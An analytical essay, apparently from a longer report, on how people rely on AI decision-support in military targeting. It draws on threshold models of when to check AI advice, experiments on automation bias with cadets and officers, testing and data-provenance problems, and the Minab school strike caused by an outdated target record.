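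Even professionals misjudge what a positive test result means. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet physicians often give the figure as 80%. In the paper's experiment, 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, after reading that dengue was very rare in Europe. One of their two AI advisers was trained on data with far too many dengue cases. As participants worked with that adviser, they chose dengue increasingly often, even before they saw its advice on each case. The study was small and used laypeople, but it suggests that biased advice can distort the judgment people need to catch its errors.

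The base rate also affects what a reported accuracy means. Israel reportedly used a system called Lavender to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Fortune (2024) reported that the system was 90% accurate and that its list held as many as 37,000 people at one point, but it could not verify these claims, which came from unnamed intelligence officers. According to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the 90% figure came from an intelligence unit's cross-check of a random sample of the system's predictions.

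If the unit sampled people whom Lavender had marked as militants, p was about 0.9, and a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people marked by mistake. This is consistent with a Lieber Institute article, which states that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. If the unit sampled everyone with a score, the 90% is a poor measure of accuracy for the people on the list, and the share of mistakes among them could have been much higher.

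Commanders partly determine p when they choose the score at which a person becomes a target. Wolf (2025) uses Lavender as an illustration in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, but notes that the accuracy of the reports is uncertain. In his hypothetical example, someone who fits a profile completely is a target with 99% probability, but only half of all targets fit it completely. Lowering the threshold to a 90% fit would find more of the remaining targets but also put more civilians on the list.

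### How the four differences enter the model

L and B represent the stakes. The threshold for acting rises only when a wrong action becomes worse relative to a missed opportunity, so higher stakes do not always call for more caution. If both losses grow in proportion, the threshold stays the same, but a check accurate enough to help becomes easier to justify, provided its cost does not grow as well.

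Verification enters through d and f. It also determines whether anybody learns how often past recommendations were right, without which nobody can estimate p.

Time pressure raises c, and it may lower d if people who rush a check miss more. Better design can reduce c even if p stays the same. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that if the burden of checking is what limits use, buyers should ask vendors whether a system signals when it is wrong and whether they can trace its citations. An analyst who can open the original image with one click can check a label faster than one who has to search for it.

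Accountability determines whose losses the decision-maker counts. In the case where L is 50 and B is 1, if a check adds a loss of 0.3, checking is the best choice, with an expected loss of about 0.85. But an officer who expects to answer for a missed launcher and rarely for a wrong strike may behave as though L were 5. She then calculates an expected loss of 0.25 for acting unchecked and about 0.40 for checking, so she skips the check. An officer who answered only for wrong strikes would have an incentive to decline too often.

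### What the model leaves out

The biggest practical difficulty is that officers rarely know p. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) assumes that users may see overall benchmarks but not how reliable a system is on their particular task. Testing can narrow the uncertainty, but it takes many cases. With L at 50, B at 1 and a check that costs 0.2, skipping the check is justified only if the system errs less than about 0.6% of the time. Under the statistical rule Lijo uses, showing this with 95% confidence would take nearly 480 audited recommendations without a mistake. Those recommendations would also have to resemble future cases, and an enemy who changes his camouflage can make the results out of date.

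A false belief about p can do considerable damage. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the author of some financial briefs made errors at a tenth of its true rate. Compared with when it knew the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%. The reviewer was following explicit costs in its instructions, so the result may not apply to people. A rule that does not depend on p can limit the damage. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when to inspect an AI's work on a task with several steps, suggests that researchers explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the system's estimated accuracy.

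The model also assumes that errors are independent. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of mistakes would together miss only 4%. But if both rely on the same evidence, such as the outdated maps at Minab, they may still miss 20%. A second AI model may not be independent either. Kuhle cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time. Shared errors can also make many recommendations wrong on the same night, and averaging over individual decisions hides this danger.

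Finally, the model adds up all losses on one scale, although different people bear them. A civilian killed in a mistaken strike does not benefit from the officer's good average results. Law and ethics may rule out some of these trade-offs. In Wolf's reading, the duty to take "feasible" precautions lets states weigh the civilian lives that a check would save against its military disadvantages, such as delay. States may not use the same reasoning to set aside the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, and the law has its own rules for cases of doubt. The threshold formula can therefore identify a strike with a poor expected outcome, but not establish that a strike is permissible.

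### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers who measure appropriate reliance usually ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice and let them reconsider. They then calculate two shares. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switch to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. A perfect user scores 1 on both. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, people with the balanced adviser averaged 0.55 on relative AI reliance and 0.58 on relative self-reliance. With the adviser that favoured dengue, they scored 0.12 and 0.75, so they resisted wrong advice more often but accepted right advice much less often.

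These scores count every mistake equally, whereas *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) weighs mistakes by their consequences. Its baseline is the payoff from always following whichever is better on average, the AI or the human. Its benchmark is the payoff of a rational person who picks the better of the two in each case, as far as the available information allows. It divides a real person's shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases.

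The distinction changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment that used questions from a law school admission test. The researchers who ran it had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. A warning to trust the AI less would not have helped much, because people needed to know which answers to doubt. In the earlier model, this means a higher d and a lower f.

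*CRiDiT* (2026) measures the gap between a person's trust in a system and the system's estimated trustworthiness while the person is using it. It issues a warning when the gap exceeds a tolerance, which designers should set lower for riskier uses. The same tolerance applies to too much trust and too little, although the harm they cause can differ greatly, as the table above shows.

All of these measures would be hard to apply in a military headquarters. The two shares and Guo and colleagues' framework require a record of the judgment a person made before seeing the advice, which Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments collected. An analyst who first sees an image with a yellow box already on it has no earlier judgment to record. Using any of the measures also requires knowing who was right. They suit advice that a person can accept or reject, such as a label, better than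 a summary of forty intelligence reports, which may shape a commander's view without prompting a decision to accept or reject it.

### Is calibrated trust the right aim?

Benk and Sokol argue that the problem is more fundamental than measurement. Trust can be calibrated only if someone knows which outputs are correct, the standard for judging them is stable, and the decision's goals and options are already fixed. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail who asks an AI tool for advice as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, which has no shelter, and she slips in the rain and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was justified, but the path's length was the wrong thing to ask about.

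They make the same objection to Guo and colleagues, whose framework they say works only when the decision problem is already settled. They would treat delegating to an AI as one of several strategies, along with following a rule or proceeding in small steps, and would have AI help people work out their goals and options. They concede that calling the hiker's decision a success will seem absurd, however sound her reasoning was.

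The objection has little force when software labels a launcher, but it is stronger when software ranks targets by their importance to a campaign, because any figures for p, L and B would be largely invented. Even then an officer must decide whether to act, and Benk and Sokol give her no test for when she has deliberated enough. Their argument is more useful to rule-writers. They point out that people often choose a strategy before a case arises to make the eventual decision easier, and a reliance standard is one such strategy. Rule-writers could use tests to set thresholds and checks for narrow tasks such as labelling vehicles, and decide in advance which questions staff should not delegate to the software at all.

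## How high stakes change reliance on AI

In the threshold model, the worse a mistaken strike is relative to a missed target, the more certain an officer should be before striking. Several experiments have tested whether people behave this way, using soldiers, cadets and civilians in military scenarios. Their main findings conflict, partly because researchers used the terms "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" for different measurements.

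### Two opposed predictions

Many legal and ethical scholars expect people to defer to machines in war. Kahn and colleagues give several reasons why officers might. Those who must decide quickly may hand decisions to software even when they know it makes mistakes. Those who know their own limits may expect too much of a machine, and the average officer may lack the technical knowledge to see where it is likely to fail. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe another reason, "moral buffering". A person who orders a strike on her own judgment may suffer lasting guilt if it goes wrong. If she followed a system's recommendation, she can tell herself that the system shares the blame. On this account, people are more tempted to defer as decisions become more serious.

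Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that much of the legal and ethical literature overlooks this evidence. Kahn and colleagues also cite psychological research in which people blame a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act. An officer who feels the same way has a reason to refuse a doubtful strike, whether a person or an AI recommended it. Some evidence suggests that soldiers are wary too. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites a study in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire.

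People may also ignore an AI's advice. Dobos and colleagues point out that both optimists, who expect AI support to make soldiers' choices more ethical, and pessimists, who expect it to do more harm than good, assume soldiers will take its output into account.

Testing which prediction is right requires raising the stakes for some decisions and keeping everything else the same. Only two of the main experiments did anything like this, one with Israeli military personnel and one with senior American officers. The others are useful for showing how people use advice in a military scenario, but they do not show whether higher stakes change that use. Comparing soldiers with civilians does not show this either, because the two groups differ in much more than the stakes they face.

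### Aircraft identification and knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft in pictures that hid some of these features, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomized whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its answer was right.

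Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with participants' "AI background," a score combining their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. In their view, beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and experts rely on it about as much as they should.

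The data support the shape of this curve better than they support that interpretation. The advice was wrong about as often as it was right, so a changed answer could be a mistake or a correction. The curve therefore shows how readily people changed their minds, not how often they were misled. There is some evidence that experts also judged better. Among people who had done badly during practice, accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But the right-hand end of the curve, where AI background is highest, is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale of AI background, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

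If individuals follow the curve as they learn about AI, a brief introduction could make a wary officer rely on it too much. The survey cannot show whether they do, because it compared different people at one time. It also had no civilian scenario to compare with the military one, which Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge. Nor did it vary the consequences of a mistake.

### West Point cadets and civilians

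In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, recruited through a course required for all cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Their main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
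|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate of this error when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

By either measure, cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians. The lower rates, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians, are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The higher rates, 8.3% and 18.2%, come from a regression limited to rounds in which the AI was wrong. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, but the change of denominator explains nearly all of the increase. If the AI was wrong in exactly half of the easier rounds, the unadjusted rates for those rounds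 would be 7.8% and 18.0%.

Even the higher rates understate how often wrong advice displaced a right answer, because they include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the real rounds were equally accurate, cadets gave up about 10% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and civilians about 35%. These estimates are rough because the real rounds were timed and the practice rounds were not.

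The figures for rejected advice are harder to interpret because Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching to it. A cadet who identified an aircraft as friendly, saw that the AI had also classified it as friendly and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues used these figures to conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

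The data appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, because the totals would be far smaller without them. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had advice, whether or not it agreed with the cadet. The article reports 516. For the civilians, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the article reports 1,592. Most of the "rejections" of correct advice were therefore probably agreements. The AI was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' rounds, so 229 real rejections would mean that the cadets refused 89% of its right answers. For the civilians, the figure would be 90%.

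The 45% is therefore not a rate of algorithm aversion, and it cannot show that aversion was more common than automation bias. The true rate depends on how many first answers were wrong. If the cadets were as accurate as they had been in practice, correct advice contradicted their first answer about 59 times, and they accepted it 29 times, or about half. If they got only 65% of their first answers right, they accepted such advice about a third of the time. Kahn and colleagues note that someone who keeps her first answer may be confident in it without distrusting the AI.

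It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped. Yet in their regression, AI background did not predict the error, which gives little support to the idea that knowing more about AI protects people from it. The civilians answered in 2022, came from nine countries and were mostly women, whereas the cadets answered in 2025 at one American institution and were mostly men. The regression adjusts for sex but cannot separate the effects of the year, the country and the kind of person who applies to West Point.

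The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. It is sensible to rely more on an adviser described as well tested, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, so cadets who trusted the description gained nothing from it.

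### Approving strikes at different levels of collateral damage

*Black Box Warfare* comes closer to an actual targeting decision. Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They set out to learn whether decision-makers would defer more to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because of worries about AI's limitations and about accountability, according to a University of Haifa project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

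Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI system. Shereshevsky reports that this was especially true when expected collateral damage was high, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. This is the most direct support for the second prediction, that people grow warier of machines when more lives are at stake.

The pattern could also arise if the stakes did not affect people's trust in AI. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right 95% of the time and the AI 90% of the time. If a wrong strike is five times as bad as a missed target, the model's threshold for acting is 83%, and she should approve recommendations from both. If heavy collateral damage makes a wrong strike 15 times as bad, the threshold is about 94%, and she should approve only the human analysts' recommendations. She trusts the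 AI as much as before, but the small difference in her trust between the AI and the analysts now changes her decision. If a wrong strike is 50 times as bad, she should refuse both, and the gap in approval disappears. To distinguish this from growing distrust, researchers would need to ask participants how likely they thought each recommendation was to be right, as well as whether they would approve it.

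The finding about automation bias also doesn't establish that people catch a machine's mistakes, because it compares their reliance on machines with their reliance on humans. If officers approved 90% of wrong recommendations from analysts and 80% of wrong ones from software, they would appear averse to AI even though they approved most of its mistakes.

When participants received more detailed information with the recommendations, the gap between human and AI sources disappeared. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes the extra detail as "explainable AI" features and reports that it led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. The detail improved decisions only if it helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones. In the consumer experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more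 accurate. Detail can mislead in targeting too. A recommendation to strike the school at Minab could have listed several accurate facts about a former military site, each making the strike look better supported. To test whether explanations help, an experiment would have to attach equally detailed explanations to right and wrong recommendations and count how many of each kind people approved.

### What senior US officers say they trust

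In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many of the country's future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army used in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied at random in features such as the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilian casualties and the number of soldiers it saved. The officers rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. This design, called a conjoint experiment, allowed Lushenko to estimate how much each feature affected trust.

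Civilian casualties affected officers' trust in AI the most. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest number of casualties than at the lowest (0 to 2). Precision had about a third of that effect, with average trust of 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted fully autonomous systems less than those that left some control to a person (0.59 against 0.68), and they trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. Trust in fully autonomous strike systems fell by more than the separate effects of autonomy and purpose would explain.

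Officers considered the benefits of acting as well as the danger. They generally trusted a system more when it saved more soldiers or contributed more to the mission. One wrote that he or she would distrust a system that killed one or two thousand civilians to save a couple of soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties if it saved at least as many American troops. This officer was weighing both losses in the model.

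Lushenko concludes that the results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers' trust in a technology depends on how it is described. But each description stated how many people the technology had killed and saved, which nobody knows when a recommendation appears on the screen. An officer who distrusts a system because it has killed many civilians is judging its record, and could judge a human unit the same way. The study did not include a human adviser for comparison or give officers a recommendation to accept or reject. Even at the highest number of casualties, average trust was 0.47, near the middle of the scale, so the typical response was closer to indifference than to strong distrust.

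### Simulated decisions to kill

The Australian Army funded an experiment in which participants had to decide whether to shoot. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. They played a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared, carrying a weapon in some clips and a phone or camera in others. Participants could click a mouse to shoot, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that recognises objects in video, and some of the labels were wrong.

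The labels, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw for themselves, partly because the researchers had told them that the labels could be wrong. In a longer report on the same experiments, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

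However, the results suggest that these trainees were often confident and wrong. In one series of clips, they made the right decision much less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, they imply that the trainees were right about 93% of the time with the rifle and 29% with the camera, even in the clearer version of the video, which means that most of them shot a person holding a camera. Although there were many mistakes to prevent, accurate labels did not detectably prevent them. The sample was small, though, and where a decision was otherwise a toss-up, the margin of error allows for an effect of about ten percentage points in either direction.

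Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and Wagner found almost the reverse in a 2024 study that Lushenko cites as evidence of overtrust in decisions to kill. Participants, who were not soldiers, briefly saw images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Nobody's life was at risk, but the scenario was about killing, and people still deferred to random advice.

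### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Were the stakes varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Changed answers | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Changed answers | No |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approval of strikes | Yes, by collateral damage |
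| Lushenko | Senior US officers | Stated trust | Yes, by casualties and purpose |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Decisions to shoot | No |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | Reversed decisions | No |

The same person can score low on one measure of reliance, how often she changes her answer to match an AI's, and high on another, how often she approves strikes it recommends. She might keep her own identification of an aircraft when an AI contradicts it, yet approve its recommendation to strike a building she has never looked at. She had already made a judgment about the aircraft, but she may never have formed one about the building because the recommendation came first. Targeting staff are often in the second situation, since the software usually finds the target before they do.

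How much people could see for themselves may explain more of the variation in reliance than the stakes do. The Australian trainees still had the stranger on their screens when the label appeared, and the labels had no detectable effect. Holbrook and colleagues' participants, who had only a memory of an image, deferred to the AI. Horowitz and Kahn's results fit this pattern. People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and those who had failed every practice round followed the AI more often than those with perfect scores (over 25% of the time against 18%). Comparisons across such different experiments are suggestive at best, but this could explain why people who look wary in one task can look gullible in another.

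Warnings about mistakes also varied. The Australian researchers warned participants that the labels might be wrong, whereas Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that the adviser had been extensively tested. A warning alone cannot explain the Australian result, because the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments also read a warning and still followed their assistant. But the trainees in the Australian study could check a label against the picture, while the students often had no way to check an argument about physics.

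None of the experiments made people feel what a commander feels. Kahn and colleagues' cadets earned a small amount of course credit for finishing, whether or not their answers were right. Lushenko concedes that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that affect decisions in a crisis. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who earned money for right answers and learned their results at once rejected more of the AI's mistakes. Fear is different from a small prize, though. It might make an officer examine the evidence more closely, or make her welcome a confident-sounding answer from a machine. The crew of the Vincennes were under extreme stress when they overrode a system that was right.

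Finally, the samples differ in experience. Cadets and trainee officers have not commanded in war, and senior officers at a war college are not the analysts who confirm labels. The Israeli personnel are probably the closest to real users, but they belong to one military whose AI targeting has been intensely controversial. Some may have been wary of AI because of what they had heard.

### Fewer approvals do not mean better judgment

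In the Israeli result, officers approved fewer strikes when the recommendation came from an AI. This suggests that they did not approve the AI's recommendations automatically, but it doesn't show that human oversight works, because a lower approval rate is consistent with both good and bad judgment. Suppose an AI recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and officers approve 60 of them. Those 60 could all be right, or they could include all 20 of the wrong ones.

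| | Right strikes approved | Wrong strikes approved | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers cannot tell them apart | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| Officers usually can | 58 | 2 | 3% |

Both groups have a 60% approval rate, so that figure doesn't distinguish them. If the same officers would have approved 75 strikes on a human analyst's recommendation, both groups would also look averse to AI. The first group's caution has some value because it prevents eight wrong strikes, three more than if the officers had approved 75 at random. But it also blocks 32 right ones, and each strike that goes ahead is as likely to be a mistake as it would have been without that caution.

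Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad the two errors are, as in the threshold model. In Guo and colleagues' terms, a lower approval rate may reduce the loss from following AI too often without changing the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

The experiments that included wrong advice are more informative on this point, and their results are less reassuring. Wrong advice misled cadets less often than it misled civilians, but it still misled them in rounds where they could have found the answer by looking carefully. Wrong labels did not detectably mislead the Australian trainees, but correct labels did not help them either. Ignoring all advice protects people from a system's mistakes but leaves their own mistakes uncorrected.

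### What the stakes imply for a reliance standard

In one large Israeli sample, people who could see that a strike would cause heavy collateral damage were less willing to approve it on an AI's recommendation than on a human's. There is no good evidence that high stakes make people better at recognising which of the AI's recommendations are wrong. A reliance standard therefore cannot treat the seriousness of a decision as a safeguard in itself.

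Relying on people's sense of the stakes also requires that they know what the stakes are. In the Israeli experiments, participants knew how much collateral damage to expect. In an actual operation, the estimate of collateral damage may come from the same system, or the same outdated database, as the target. The people who approved the strike at Minab would have had no special reason for caution if their records showed a military site without a school. A rule requiring more checking above a certain estimate of civilian harm would fail in the same way, unless somebody first had to check the estimate against other evidence.

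Many errors also begin where the stakes are least visible. An analyst who confirms that a shape is a launcher may be checking the hundredth object the AI has flagged that day, with no casualty estimate beside it. A commander who later considers the possible deaths may be cautious, but his caution won't correct a wrong label unless he or his lawyer goes back to the image. A standard that scales its checks to the harm a mistake could do should apply them to every step that can cause the mistake, including steps before anyone is deciding whether to kill.

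Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany have proposed a rule that depends more directly on the stakes. Strikes based on AI recommendations would be presumed illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or would be allowed only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky and Shany are mainly concerned that AI could enable armies to carry out far more lawful strikes than before, so they do not offer the rule as a remedy for misplaced trust. As such a remedy, it would still have the advantage of not requiring an officer to sense which recommendation is wrong. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" would be difficult to define and that the rule could encourage an enemy to place its forces among civilians. The rule would also depend on an accurate estimate of civilian harm.

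The experiments are more useful for deciding how to test a standard than for setting its thresholds. Armed forces could insert recommendations they know to be wrong into realistic exercises and record how many wrong and how many right recommendations their staff approve. They could then see whether explanations or statements about testing help staff tell right recommendations from wrong ones or only lead them to approve more of both. The cadets' response to the phrase "extensive testing" shows why such statements matter. If a unit tells its analysts that a system is well tested, many will rely on it more, so a standard should require that the statement be true for the place and conditions in which they use it.

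None of this yet requires a separate rule for war, since a rule that demands more checking when a mistake would be worse can also cover hospitals. The stakes change how much certainty a person needs, but she still needs a way to get it. Some participants could look for themselves, which many users of military AI will not be able to do.

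## What can be checked before and after a military decision

Armed forces can test an AI system before issuing it, compare its advice with other sources before acting, and find out afterwards whether the advice was right. The first two checks matter more for armed forces than for consumers, because armed forces often cannot tell soon after a strike whether the advice was right. Consumers can often skip those checks because they soon see whether the advice worked.

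### Testing before a system is issued

US defence bodies call the aim of testing "justified confidence", a phrase the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence used in its 2021 final report. It means trusting a system as far as the evidence supports, for the tasks and conditions the evidence covers. This is close to calibration, but it also requires the confidence to be based on evidence. An analyst who correctly guesses that a detector is right nine times in ten is well calibrated, but her confidence is not justified if she would have guessed the same about a detector that was right six times in ten.

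A detector's test score depends on which images the testers choose. Suppose a detector labels 95% of vehicles correctly in desert and 60% in snow. On a test with nine desert images for every snowy one, it scores 91.5%. That score is accurate for the test, but a unit in the Arctic that relies on it will expect the detector to mislabel about one vehicle in 12, when it will actually mislabel about two in five.

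Early versions of Maven show how poorly an object detector can perform in unfamiliar conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, gives figures from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Developers initially trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. In new terrain with uncertain conditions, the models detected less than 30% of objects correctly, and at times less than 10%. The models date from around 2017, so these figures are weak evidence of how today's software performs.

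An enemy makes testing harder because he can choose the conditions a system will face. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a US military research project in which engineers spent six days training a detector to spot Marines walking around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it unnoticed, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. Testers can add these tricks to the next test, but an enemy will look for ones they have not thought of. Users may not notice when he finds one, because if the detector misses a missile launcher in a field, they see the same result as if the field were empty.

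Test results also become outdated when the software changes. After the strike on the school at Minab, US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Any test done before those changes was of a version that staff no longer use. Someone has to repeat the relevant tests, preferably someone independent, because the company that sells a system and the office that buys it both want it to pass.

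The United States has reduced its capacity for independent testing. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic tests of major systems, separately from the programmes that buy them. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the director's office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, arguing that some of its functions were redundant. The cut leaves fewer people to oversee tests just as software updates require more of them, though it does not show that any faulty decision aid went undetected as a result.

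Even a thorough test covers only the tasks testers include. Maven could have recognised every building in a set of test images and still displayed an old record for the school at Minab. To find that weakness, testers would have had to include records they knew were outdated and check whether the software flagged them or the staff using it noticed them.

### Where the information comes from

Data provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, when it was collected and who has changed it since. An officer needs this record to tell whether two pieces of evidence are independent.

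Suppose one target record in 20 is wrong. An officer sees a building marked as military in Maven, then opens a second program, which also marks it as military. If both programs draw on the same database, the second will show the same marking whether or not the record is right, so it provides no check and the chance of a mistake is still 5%. Suppose instead that she compares the record with a new satellite image, and that such images contradict 80% of wrong records and 5% of right ones. If the image matches the record, the chance of a mistake falls to about 1.1%.

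The date on a record can mislead her too. It may show when somebody last reviewed the record, which can be years after anybody last collected evidence about the site. A review that adds no evidence makes the record look more current without making it more reliable. The date can also disappear as information passes between systems. If a map marks every target with the same symbol, a classification from ten years ago looks the same as one from this morning. A useful rule on provenance would require the screen to show both the date of the newest evidence and the date of the last review.

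Outdated information caused mistaken strikes long before AI decision support existed. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, cites the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which reportedly happened because the United States relied on an outdated map. Modern targeting software can change how quickly an old record reaches the people who act on it, and how many of them see it in a form that looks finished.

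### The strike on the school at Minab

The building that became the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, Iranians fenced it off from the base, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had been visible online for years, but US records still classified it as part of the base.

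On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, three missiles hit the school compound in Minab in quick succession. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), put it at 168 children and 14 teachers.

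The most firmly reported cause is the outdated record. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report of March 11 on the military's preliminary findings. According to those findings, officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the military's main target records.

At least one analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The tool had no link to MIDB, the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule,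 and in 2020 Congress's audit office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

The New York Times also reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, some three years after satellite pictures began to show the fence and the separate entrance. The imagery may therefore have contradicted the older classification, and someone who compared the two closely might have seen the mistake without a new picture.

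Other reports suggest officials knew the information might be too old. Three unnamed sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, for "expediency", even though the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts. Analysts had not finished updating the records before the bombing began. Central Command did not respond when The New Arab asked about this account. US doctrine offers an optional procedure, target vetting, in which specialists check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether anyone began vetting for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

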